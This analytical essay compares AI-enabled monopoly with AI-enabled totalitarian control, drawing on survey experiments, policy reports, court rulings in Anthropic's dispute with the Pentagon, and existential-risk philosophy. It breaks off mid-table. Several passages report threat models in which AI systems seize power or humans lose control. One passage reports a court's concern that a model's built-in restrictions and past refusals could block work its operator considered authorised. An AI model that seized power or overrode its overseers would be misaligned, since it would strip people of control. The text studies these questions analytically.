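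Secrecy also distorts the comparison between monopoly and repression. An American court could make Google disclose what it paid for default placement, but the figures for one week's detentions in Xinjiang come from a leaked bulletin, which the Chinese government calls fabricated. The evidence of monopoly is therefore stronger partly because the United States is more open than China.

A harm can also escape notice because it builds up slowly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use when safety work looks for vivid catastrophes and single incidents. The paper is about AI safety assessments, but police databases could raise the same problem if a force gained access to one more set of records each year and no single year looked alarming. The paper also warns that not every change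 is evidence of harm, which applies equally to police databases.

Requiring strong evidence may also leave people unprotected from the harms that critics of speculation care about. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said there "hasn't been massive evidence" of discrimination by AI and called action against it a solution in search of a problem. Someone could make the same objection to action on personal agents, since the danger that their owners will exploit customers is still a forecast.

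### What the calculation leaves out

Adding up units of harm hides who suffers them. Ten units might be a few dollars lost by each of millions of renters, or ten years in prison for one man. Loi and colleagues want to treat basic rights as limits that benefits elsewhere cannot outweigh. They direct this argument against longtermists, but it doesn't support putting monopoly first either. Someone who takes rights that seriously should worry more about a government that detains people for their religion than about a firm that overcharges advertisers, even if the advertisers' losses are easier to prove.

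The calculation also doesn't account for whether a loss can be repaired. A court can order a monopolist to compensate its customers, but nobody could compensate the subjects of a permanent dictatorship, whose rulers would also stop them from correcting other mistakes. This is a reason to give the totalitarian outcome extra weight, but only to the extent that the claim of permanence is credible.

Most important for a government with a budget, spending on the larger danger doesn't always prevent more harm. Suppose a sum spent on antitrust enforcement prevents 30% of the 10 units of monopoly harm, or 3 units. The same sum spent on restricting surveillance lowers the chance of the totalitarian order from 1% to 0.95%, which prevents an expected loss of 0.0005 × 2,000 = 1 unit. Antitrust is then the better use of the money, although it deals with the smaller expected loss. If the restrictions lowered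 the chance to 0.85%, both uses would prevent the same expected loss.

El Louadi can't easily use this point, because his own table of risks rates power concentration as hard to do much about. The slow progress of the remedies against Google supports that rating. Restricting surveillance is not obviously easier, since a government that wants to watch people can change the law, but a city council can at least decide not to buy surveillance cameras.

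### Whether one worry crowds out another

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the scarcity claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

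Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

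Headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing such threats, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made people think AI slightly more capable of causing them. In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

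In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. The evidence therefore counts against a large distraction effect on individuals, at least after they read a few headlines.

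*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum post, takes the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but a legislature that spends a month on one bill can't spend it on another, and a foundation can't give the same dollar twice. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes made the same unqualified claim when she publicised the study, and the study's title makes it too. She is more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones. The headlines in the study also concerned threats to human existence, so a warning about dictatorship might have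 a different effect.

### What policymakers pay attention to

Evidence about institutions is less rigorous, but it also gives the distraction claim little support. Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim premise by premise and find it largely unsupported. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models but signed others on deepfakes. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These are only examples, and one of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause. The paper accepts that there may be some trade-offs, because a measure that reduces bias may not reduce the risk of extinction.

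*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks in reports by American state committees on AI with those in academic research on people and computers. It covered all 18 committees that had published a report. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
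| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 51% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 16% | 41% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

None of these committees' reports talk about rogue machines, so such talk cannot explain why few of them discuss concentrated power, the subject El Louadi says it pushes aside. One possible explanation is whom the committees listened to. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. The number of reports that mention a risk is only a rough guide to how seriously the committees took it, and the federal government may behave differently.

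*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Security, robustness and governance risks came up more often than most social and economic ones. That is consistent with some crowding out, but security agencies might write more documents about security regardless of the debate about extinction. To test the scarcity claim properly, researchers would have to check whether a sudden rise in concern about one danger reduced the staff, money or legislative time devoted to another.

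There is also reason to doubt the premise that work on one harm takes effort away from another in the case of monopoly and totalitarianism. Competition lawyers do most of the work on monopoly, while privacy regulators, human rights groups and courts do most of the work on state surveillance, and neither group can easily do the other's job. They do compete for journalists' interest and charitable money, so the premise is probably true in part.

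### The cost of calling it present

If people hear that AI-led totalitarianism has already arrived, they may decide that resistance is useless. El Louadi fears that predictions of extinction cause a similar paralysis, but he does not measure it. The closest evidence weakly suggests the opposite. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. It also argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want the public to mobilise, and the messages they tested were not about dictatorship. Worried people may also still do nothing. But the study gives no reason to think that describing a harm as near makes people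 give up.

False alarms are a more likely problem. Someone in London who reads that totalitarianism is here can see opposition parties and newspapers that criticise the government, and may take the next warning less seriously. This would do the most damage if the later warning were accurate. None of the studies described here tested this effect, and its size would presumably depend on how much people trusted whoever gave the first warning.

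Calling the risk "present" could also help governments that want emergency powers. An official who says a foreign power is using AI to build a totalitarian order can ask for more surveillance at home, or for AI weapons with fewer controls. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* observes that technology critical to national defence usually has an easier time avoiding oversight. That is an opinion essay, and it doesn't show that the word "present" makes voters accept such powers. The danger is still worth taking seriously because these powers would resemble the totalitarianism they were meant to prevent.

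### The cost of calling it hypothetical

Politicians have used this label against legislation. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress complained that California's bill on large AI models had a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he said that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. The label can therefore feature in a successful campaign against a safeguard, though Newsom also gave other reasons, including the burden on companies. But a year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

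Casper and colleagues compare such arguments with those that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to postpone regulation for decades. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is useful but selective, because they chose cases in which delay turned out badly and did not list cases in which a demand for evidence prevented a bad law. There was also plenty of evidence against smoking by 1965, since the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that it caused lung cancer. Tobacco is therefore a closer parallel to AI-assisted repression, which is already documented, than to a permanent dictatorship, which nobody has seen.

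Delay does the most harm when a safeguard is easy to adopt only at the start, as may be true of limits on police surveillance. Both camps of AI researchers fear this kind of path dependence, in which early choices become hard to reverse. But none of the studies described here compares how hard it is to impose limits early and late, and governments sometimes dismantle systems, as Amsterdam did with its welfare program.

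Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues, whom they criticise, want strong evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse, but a duty to disclose information need not be hard to reverse. A legislature could require police to publish how often they search face-recognition systems, how many matches are wrong and how many arrests follow. It could do this without deciding whether totalitarianism is a present or a hypothetical risk. But the governments most likely to abuse face recognition are also the least likely to pass such a law.

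## Whether monopoly is a route to totalitarian control

Monopoly and dictatorship could be stages of one process, although the case for prioritising monopoly treats them as separate dangers that compete for the same money. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loop in which companies replace workers with AI, use their profits to influence policy and public opinion, and grow richer under the resulting policies. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also depend less on its citizens. If this is right, antitrust enforcement also helps protect against dictatorship.

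Economic power, which includes market power, is control over what other people can buy, sell or earn. Someone with only economic power can refuse to deal with people but can't imprison them. Political power is the ability to make rules for everyone in a territory and enforce them with police and soldiers. Totalitarian rule needs political power, and a monopoly could lead to such rule in three ways. A firm could rule in its own right, a state could take command of a few firms that everyone depends on, or firms and rulers could trade favours that keep both in place.

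### Firms that rule in their own right

The East India Company began as a trading business and ended up with an army, tax revenue and millions of subjects. Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* compares it with SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites carry battlefield communications, and calls SpaceX more powerful and harder to control. But SpaceX governs no territory and needs government licences to launch its rockets. Even the East India Company got its trading monopoly from the Crown, which took over its territories in 1858. For a long time the company avoided interfering with its subjects' religions, because it wanted revenue rather than converts. Its history is evidence that a firm can come to rule a population, but not that it would want totalitarian control.

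No firm today is close to ruling a large country. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other, but worries that one company might pull far ahead if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AI as capable as people would probably give its own board the final say over what the AI obeys. If superintelligence followed quickly, the project could become a world government in practice. That outcome depends on a very fast advance and on governments failing to step in while they still could.

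Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a less dramatic path in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, Americans still vote, and the candidate who promises the best material benefits wins, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe. This is closer to totalitarianism than the East India Company was, because the oligarchs influence belief, but it doesn't require terror or a ban on independent organisations.

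### Zuboff's instrumentarian power

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that technology companies already have great power over people, but that it differs from totalitarian power, which works through terror and demands belief. Companies with what she calls "instrumentarian" power record what people do, predict what they will do next, and steer them towards whatever is profitable, without caring what they believe. One of her examples is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that sent players around real towns looking for imaginary creatures. Businesses paid to attract players to their premises, and the players came without anybody threatening them.

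If Zuboff is right, a monopoly can be extremely intrusive without becoming totalitarian, because a firm that sells advertising gains nothing by punishing people for their beliefs. Her distinction therefore counts against the idea that monopolies naturally lead to totalitarian control.

In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), Cory Doctorow objects that Shoshana Zuboff takes tech companies' boasts about influencing people too seriously. He thinks their power comes mainly from monopoly, and that Google can affect what people learn because nearly everyone searches there, not because it can control minds. Some of the evidence supports him. When Facebook's researchers reduced the emotional content in the feeds of nearly 690,000 users, those users' own use of emotional words changed by only about 0.1%. But small effects can matter in politics. A message that Facebook showed to about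 60 million Americans on election day in 2010 brought out an estimated 340,000 extra voters. Showing such a message only to one side's supporters could decide a close election.

A more serious problem for the distinction is that the two kinds of power can share the same data. Zuboff recognises this and uses China's social credit system as her example of a state adopting instrumentarian methods, though that system is much cruder than its reputation suggests. A better example is that American federal agencies buy commercial data. An agency that buys people's location records may be interested in their politics, even though the company that collected the records only wanted to sell advertising.

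### A state that commands a few firms

A government can more easily hide a fact or find a critic if everybody uses the same search engine and the same kind of phone, because it has to pressure only one or two companies. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in the *Indian Express*, describe a "growing fusion" of public authority and private technology, in which governments see, classify and predict through systems that companies build. They point to Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing.

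Dependence between a government and a company can give either one power over the other. In the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, thezvi reports that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia after the market fell sharply. On this account, the president could influence who ran a private company, but he did so because the company mattered so much to investors.

China's experience suggests that a state doesn't need monopolies to control an industry. In 2020 the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba, and the next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. The government said it was protecting fair competition, and Alibaba had in fact pressured merchants not to sell elsewhere. Whatever the motive, these actions weakened a powerful private company without reducing the state's ability to command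 it.

### Favours between firms and rulers

In *How Monopoly Fascism Rose Again*, Knox (2026) argues that monopolies and authoritarian governments have long helped each other and are doing so now in the United States. His main example is Amazon. After the 2024 election, the company gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and its film studio later paid $75 million to make and market a documentary about Melania Trump. Amazon also runs much of the computing behind immigration enforcement. In return, Knox argues, it has received new or larger federal contracts worth more than $255 million, followed in June 2026 by a $2.5 billion contract with the Department of Homeland Security.

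The gifts and contracts are real, but they don't show that one was given in return for the other. Amazon is the largest cloud company and would probably win some of these contracts under any president. The Homeland Security contract is worth less than 0.5% of Amazon's 2024 sales of $638 billion. Permission for a merger or the end of an antitrust case could be worth far more, yet the government's antitrust case against Amazon is still heading for trial. The administration says its immigration campaign enforces laws that Congress passed.

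Power may also lead to wealth more often than wealth leads to power. Prothom Alo's *অলিগার্কিদের বিশ্ব আর কতদিন টিকবে?*, an opinion article in a Bangladeshi newspaper, counts 59 current heads of state or government as oligarchs, meaning they have at least $20 million and have merged wealth with power. About a fifth were rich first, two-fifths gained power first, and the others acquired both together. The count is inconclusive because it leaves out rich people who influence governments without holding office, and because deciding who has "merged" wealth with power takes judgement.

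### German business and the Nazis

Knox says that Americans once learned from Nazi Germany that monopolies feed fascism. The evidence for that link is strongest for the period after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Three weeks later Hermann Göring invited about two dozen industrialists to hear Hitler speak and then asked them for money. They pledged some 3 million Reichsmarks for the coming election. IG Farben, a merger of Germany's leading chemical companies, gave 400,000, and during the war it built a factory near Auschwitz with prisoners' labour. An American tribunal later convicted 13 of 23 IG Farben defendants of plunder or using slave labour, but acquitted all of them of planning aggressive war.

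Henry Ashby Turner examined company records and private papers for *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) and found that large firms gave the Nazis little money before 1933 and that most of their political donations went to other parties, mainly conservative ones. The Nazis lived largely on members' dues and entrance fees for rallies. A few industrialists, such as the steel heir Fritz Thyssen, supported them, but most preferred the conservative Franz von Papen.

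Turner has strong evidence about who funded the party, but business could also help in other ways. Many industrialists wanted a weaker parliament and weaker trade unions, and Turner accepts that few felt much loyalty to the republic. In *Betting on Hitler* (2008), the political scientist Thomas Ferguson and the economist Hans-Joachim Voth found that about one listed firm in seven had substantial links to the Nazis, including many of the largest. Shares in these firms did 5% to 8% better than others between January and March 1933, so investors seem to have expected political connections to be profitable. However, one director's support could count as a link, and that is much weaker evidence than company money.

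It is also unclear whether monopoly was the deciding factor. German industry had been full of cartels under the emperor and the republic, and Soviet totalitarianism arose in a country that had abolished large private firms. The Nazis did find it useful that the economy was already organised, and in July 1933 they passed a law that let the economics minister force companies into cartels. Germany is therefore better evidence that a dictator can use and reward concentrated industry than that such industry leads to dictatorship.

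### The Forethought estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, estimates the likelihood of several of these routes. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. It therefore leaves out futures in which the AI itself takes over.

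Most of this risk involves heads of government. nonplus gives the highest probabilities to an autocratic country pulling ahead of the democratic ones in AI and to a democracy's leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus thinks company leaders are less likely to succeed alone, mainly because their own government would notice their growing power and could stop them.

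nonplus says that the ranges are wide and that the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. A model like this makes the guesses consistent with one another but can't make them better founded. As with the 80,000 Hours estimate described earlier, modest changes to the guesses could change the result a great deal.

The 23% is also conditional on superintelligence arriving and developers solving alignment, so it is not a forecast. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that developers solve alignment if it comes, should multiply 23% by both, which gives about 7%. The estimate is also for rule by fewer than 25 people, which is not the same as totalitarianism. A group that small could leave private life alone, and a party with thousands of leaders could be totalitarian without counting towards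 the estimate.

Even allowing for these differences, the number is high compared with the 80,000 Hours estimate for stable totalitarianism, which implies a risk of about 1.25% (0.25 × 0.05) if the technology for entrenchment exists. 80,000 Hours expects strong resistance, which probably explains part of the gap.

The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total for the dispute about monopoly. If nonplus is right, the worst danger from a dominant AI company is that a head of government will use it. Breaking up the company would not help much against an autocracy that overtakes its rivals, and could make overtaking more likely if it slowed the democracies down.

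### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Companies might also protect the public by refusing to help a government. The best recent test of this is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account, given in a court petition, of how the dispute began. By that account, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

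According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon argued that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers should not decide how it operates. Its refusal to accept the restriction is not evidence that it planned mass surveillance.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results.

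| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Largely for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government was retaliating against criticism | The statute does not require bad intent |

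In California, Judge Rita Lin had already temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her as saying that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". The government argued that Anthropic could keep secret access to its model inside military systems, but Lin found that it had no such access, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

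The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but thought them irrelevant under the second statute. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority also relied on past refusals by the model, although Anthropic had since resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

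The Pentagon said the decision completely validated its position. Anthropic disagreed and on 13 October asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed this on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly important legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

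Outside commentators are also divided. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, agrees with the Pentagon that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA calls the ruling troubling because it widens the grounds for labeling a supplier a risk. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a "warning shot" for future concentrations of power.

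Anthropic did act as a check to some extent. Mass surveillance can be legal, so its contract terms would have restricted the state more than the law does. Its refusal also made the disagreement public. But the check was weak. The Pentagon can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms, and it kept using Claude in the meantime, including to support the bombing campaign in Iran, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by The Week. The disputed restriction also protected only Americans.

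It was also a private company's decision. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that no one voted for what Anthropic is building and that the company alone decides how to use any public input. Anthropic could drop its two restrictions as it dropped the others. Judge Lin's ruling, in which an independent court applied the Constitution, is stronger evidence of a check on the state than anything in the contract.

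Market structure affects how effective a company's refusal is. If Anthropic had been the only company with a good enough model, its refusal would have been much more effective, because the Pentagon could not have done without the company. But a single company would then have had a veto over part of national defence, and the government would have had a stronger reason to compel it, as Hegseth proposed. With six suppliers, a government can more easily get round one company's refusal, but it also gains less by capturing one of them.

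### Remedies that help and remedies that conflict

Strict limits on collecting and combining personal data come closest to addressing both concerns. They weaken companies whose advantage rests on data, and they leave the state less data to demand or buy. But they can still reduce competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after Europe's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Large firms may find it easier to comply with such rules.

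A law against mass surveillance does not prevent monopoly, but unlike a contract, it binds the government whichever company it buys from. Forethought's proposals for preventing coups include setting rules for the legitimate use of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several bodies the means to prevent a seizure of power. The last proposal is compatible with competition policy, since exclusive deals between a government and one developer would harm both rival developers and the bodies that need capable AI of their own.

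Other remedies reduce one danger and can increase the other:

| Remedy | How it helps against monopoly | How it could help a repressive state |
|---|---|---|
| Making a dominant firm share data | Competitors can improve their products | More companies hold records that officials can demand |
| More suppliers of AI | Customers can leave | A government can replace a company that refuses |
| Open-weight models | Developers can't easily overcharge | The state can run a model without any company's consent |
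| Public ownership of AI | No private firm has market power | The state controls the technology directly |
| Wider powers for antitrust officials | Faster action against abuses | A ruler can reward loyal firms and threaten others |

Sharing data conflicts least, because a court can require companies to remove names and limit what they pass on. Open-weight models are harder to judge, because they can also help dissidents who don't trust any company's service. Wider antitrust powers are especially awkward for Knox, because he wants decisive action against monopolies in a country whose government he considers increasingly authoritarian. His proposal would need courts and officials independent of the president to control the cases.

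Public ownership has the sharpest conflict, because it could replace a company's control of AI with a government's. Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He suggested some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he said would take years. That proposal would suit his company better than nationalisation, but nonplus's estimate independently supports his worry about governments. Puel (2026), in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, warns that public anger at the technology companies could also bring to power politicians who would use AI as an instrument of domination.

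## How totalitarian control relates to existential risk

Most regimes that rulers or companies could build with AI would be terrible for the people living under them but would not threaten the whole human future. Some philosophers who study existential risk argue that a dictatorship that never ended could be nearly as great a loss as human extinction, even if it killed nobody.

### Why nobody has to die

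In Nick Bostrom's widely used 2013 definition, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" (quoted in Kasirzadeh 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). A risk can meet the second condition without killing anyone. If people could otherwise have spent a million years curing diseases and learning to live together better, a regime that blocks all of that destroys much of what extinction would destroy.

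Bostrom's classes of existential risk include permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never advances far, and flawed realisation, in which it masters technology and uses it badly. A world government that followed Caplan's rule of avoiding all change would be an example of stagnation. One that used very advanced AI to keep everyone obedient would be closer to flawed realisation.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes the loss as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He calls the last an unrecoverable dystopia, and the EA Forum's entry on dystopia explains how he divides it by how many of the people living in it want it:

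- In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the result. Competition might force every company and country into choices that all of them regret.
- In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The entry suggests North Korea as an arguable real example, though it is only one country.
- In a desired dystopia, most people want it, perhaps because they all accept a mistaken ideology.

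AI-led totalitarianism would normally begin as an enforced dystopia. If AI propaganda worked as well as Amodei fears, it could become a desired one once a generation had grown up believing what the regime taught. Anyone who thinks a good future is whatever people choose will have trouble calling that a catastrophe. The usual answer is that these people never had the chance to choose differently, but this requires someone outside the society to judge which wishes are genuine.

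*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom for leaving out genocide. People who commit genocide want to permanently eliminate some ways of being human, and the chapter cites Arendt's view that totalitarian ideologies aim to transform human nature itself. Nazi rule fits part of the definition of existential risk, because the people it murdered and much of their culture are gone forever. But humanity as a whole kept most of its potential after 1945. An event can be among the worst in history without being existential, so the term is a poor guide to how much a crime matters.

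### Seventy years, a thousand years and forever

Suppose that humanity could otherwise flourish for another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts. A world dictatorship that lasted 70 years, about as long as the Soviet Union, would take up 0.007% of that time. One that lasted 1,000 years would take up 0.1%, and only one that could not end would take up all of it.

By these definitions, the thousand-year regime is probably not an existential catastrophe, although it would cause enormous suffering. If 8 billion people were alive at any time and lived 80 years on average, about 100 billion people would be born under it, nearly as many as have ever lived. Caplan's 5% estimate for a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years or more therefore includes outcomes that are not existential in the strict sense.

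A shorter regime could still count as an existential catastrophe if its damage outlasted it, for example if it fell in a war that nobody survived. Whether a regime counts also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If we had only 2,000 years left, a thousand-year regime would take up half of that time.

A critic can reasonably ask what use the category of permanent regimes is, since nobody could ever confirm that a regime belonged in it. The best reply is that "permanent" is a claim about probability. A doctor can call an injury permanent while the patient is still alive because she knows why that kind of tissue doesn't heal. Similarly, we can ask how likely a regime is to fall in any given year. If that chance is *p* and stays the same, the regime's chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

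| Chance of falling each year | Lasts 70 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 93% | 37% | Practically zero |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

AI that lowered the yearly chance of a regime ending from 1% to 0.1% would make a thousand-year regime quite likely, but that regime would still almost certainly end long before a million years had passed. A nearly permanent regime would need a yearly chance closer to one in a million, and no government has lasted long enough to provide evidence that this is possible. People who think it is have to argue from a mechanism, such as the self-correcting AI ruler that 80,000 Hours describes. The chance could also change over time, falling once a regime had eliminated its rivals or rising as the world changed in ways its founders had not foreseen.

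### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Discussions of existential risk from AI have mostly been about a single decisive event. In the best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this view the decisive hypothesis. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

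She illustrates it with a hypothetical scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has spread through both democracies and autocracies. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

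Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that shocks can spread fast, but not that recovery is harder, since the world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic. She also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, saying that the complexity is realistic and shows the need for better monitoring. This is fair as a research proposal, but it doesn't make the scenario more likely, and she accepts that the model still needs testing against historical data and simulations.

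Her scenario also ends in collapse, which is almost the opposite of total control, since secret police can't run surveillance cameras without power. Surveillance contributes to the disaster by destroying trust, but no ruler ends up in charge of everything.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) connects the two outcomes better. A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more damage together than separately. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that AI could cause several harms at once, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth, and that some of them would make society worse at dealing with the others. Inequality can turn people against the state. Emergencies use up officials' time and money, as Covid did in Britain. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Rich people may not notice the damage if they have private hospitals and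 gated communities.

Bales then describes three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated in totalitarian states, monopolistic corporations or a handful of dominant countries. People could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody controls the result. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier in a society in crisis. In a footnote, he suggests that states might first weaken and then become very strong after authoritarian coups. Weimar Germany gives that sequence some historical support, though without AI.

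Bales calls all three paths speculative. He also leaves out most of the ways AI might help, such as better defences against hackers, because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. His argument can therefore establish that a polycrisis deserves study, but not how likely one is.

### Why governments might stop needing people

Kasirzadeh and Bales describe scenarios in which several things go wrong at once. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control while everything seems to be working. It argues that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today largely because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and shopping also give people influence, but much of that influence depends on people being needed. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies and countries that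 kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't.

Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people might be richer and safer than today but have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute case, they might be unable to afford land or energy, or might live under a state that treats them as a nuisance. Either outcome could happen without anyone planning it, so it could be an undesired dystopia in Ord's sense.

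Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This protects people from poverty, but they depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. An official could punish a critic by stopping the payments. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and recommends measuring it first, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make.

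Its best evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway has large oil revenues and is a stable democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Existing democracies might therefore resist the pressure better than the comparison suggests. But they would have to resist it for much longer, and with fewer people working than in an oil state, which still needs human soldiers and officials.

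### One causal story and its evidence

In these accounts, monopoly, surveillance and existential risk can all be part of one sequence of events, which ends with either somebody in total control or nobody in control, and can't be reversed. The table shows the version that ends in total control. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
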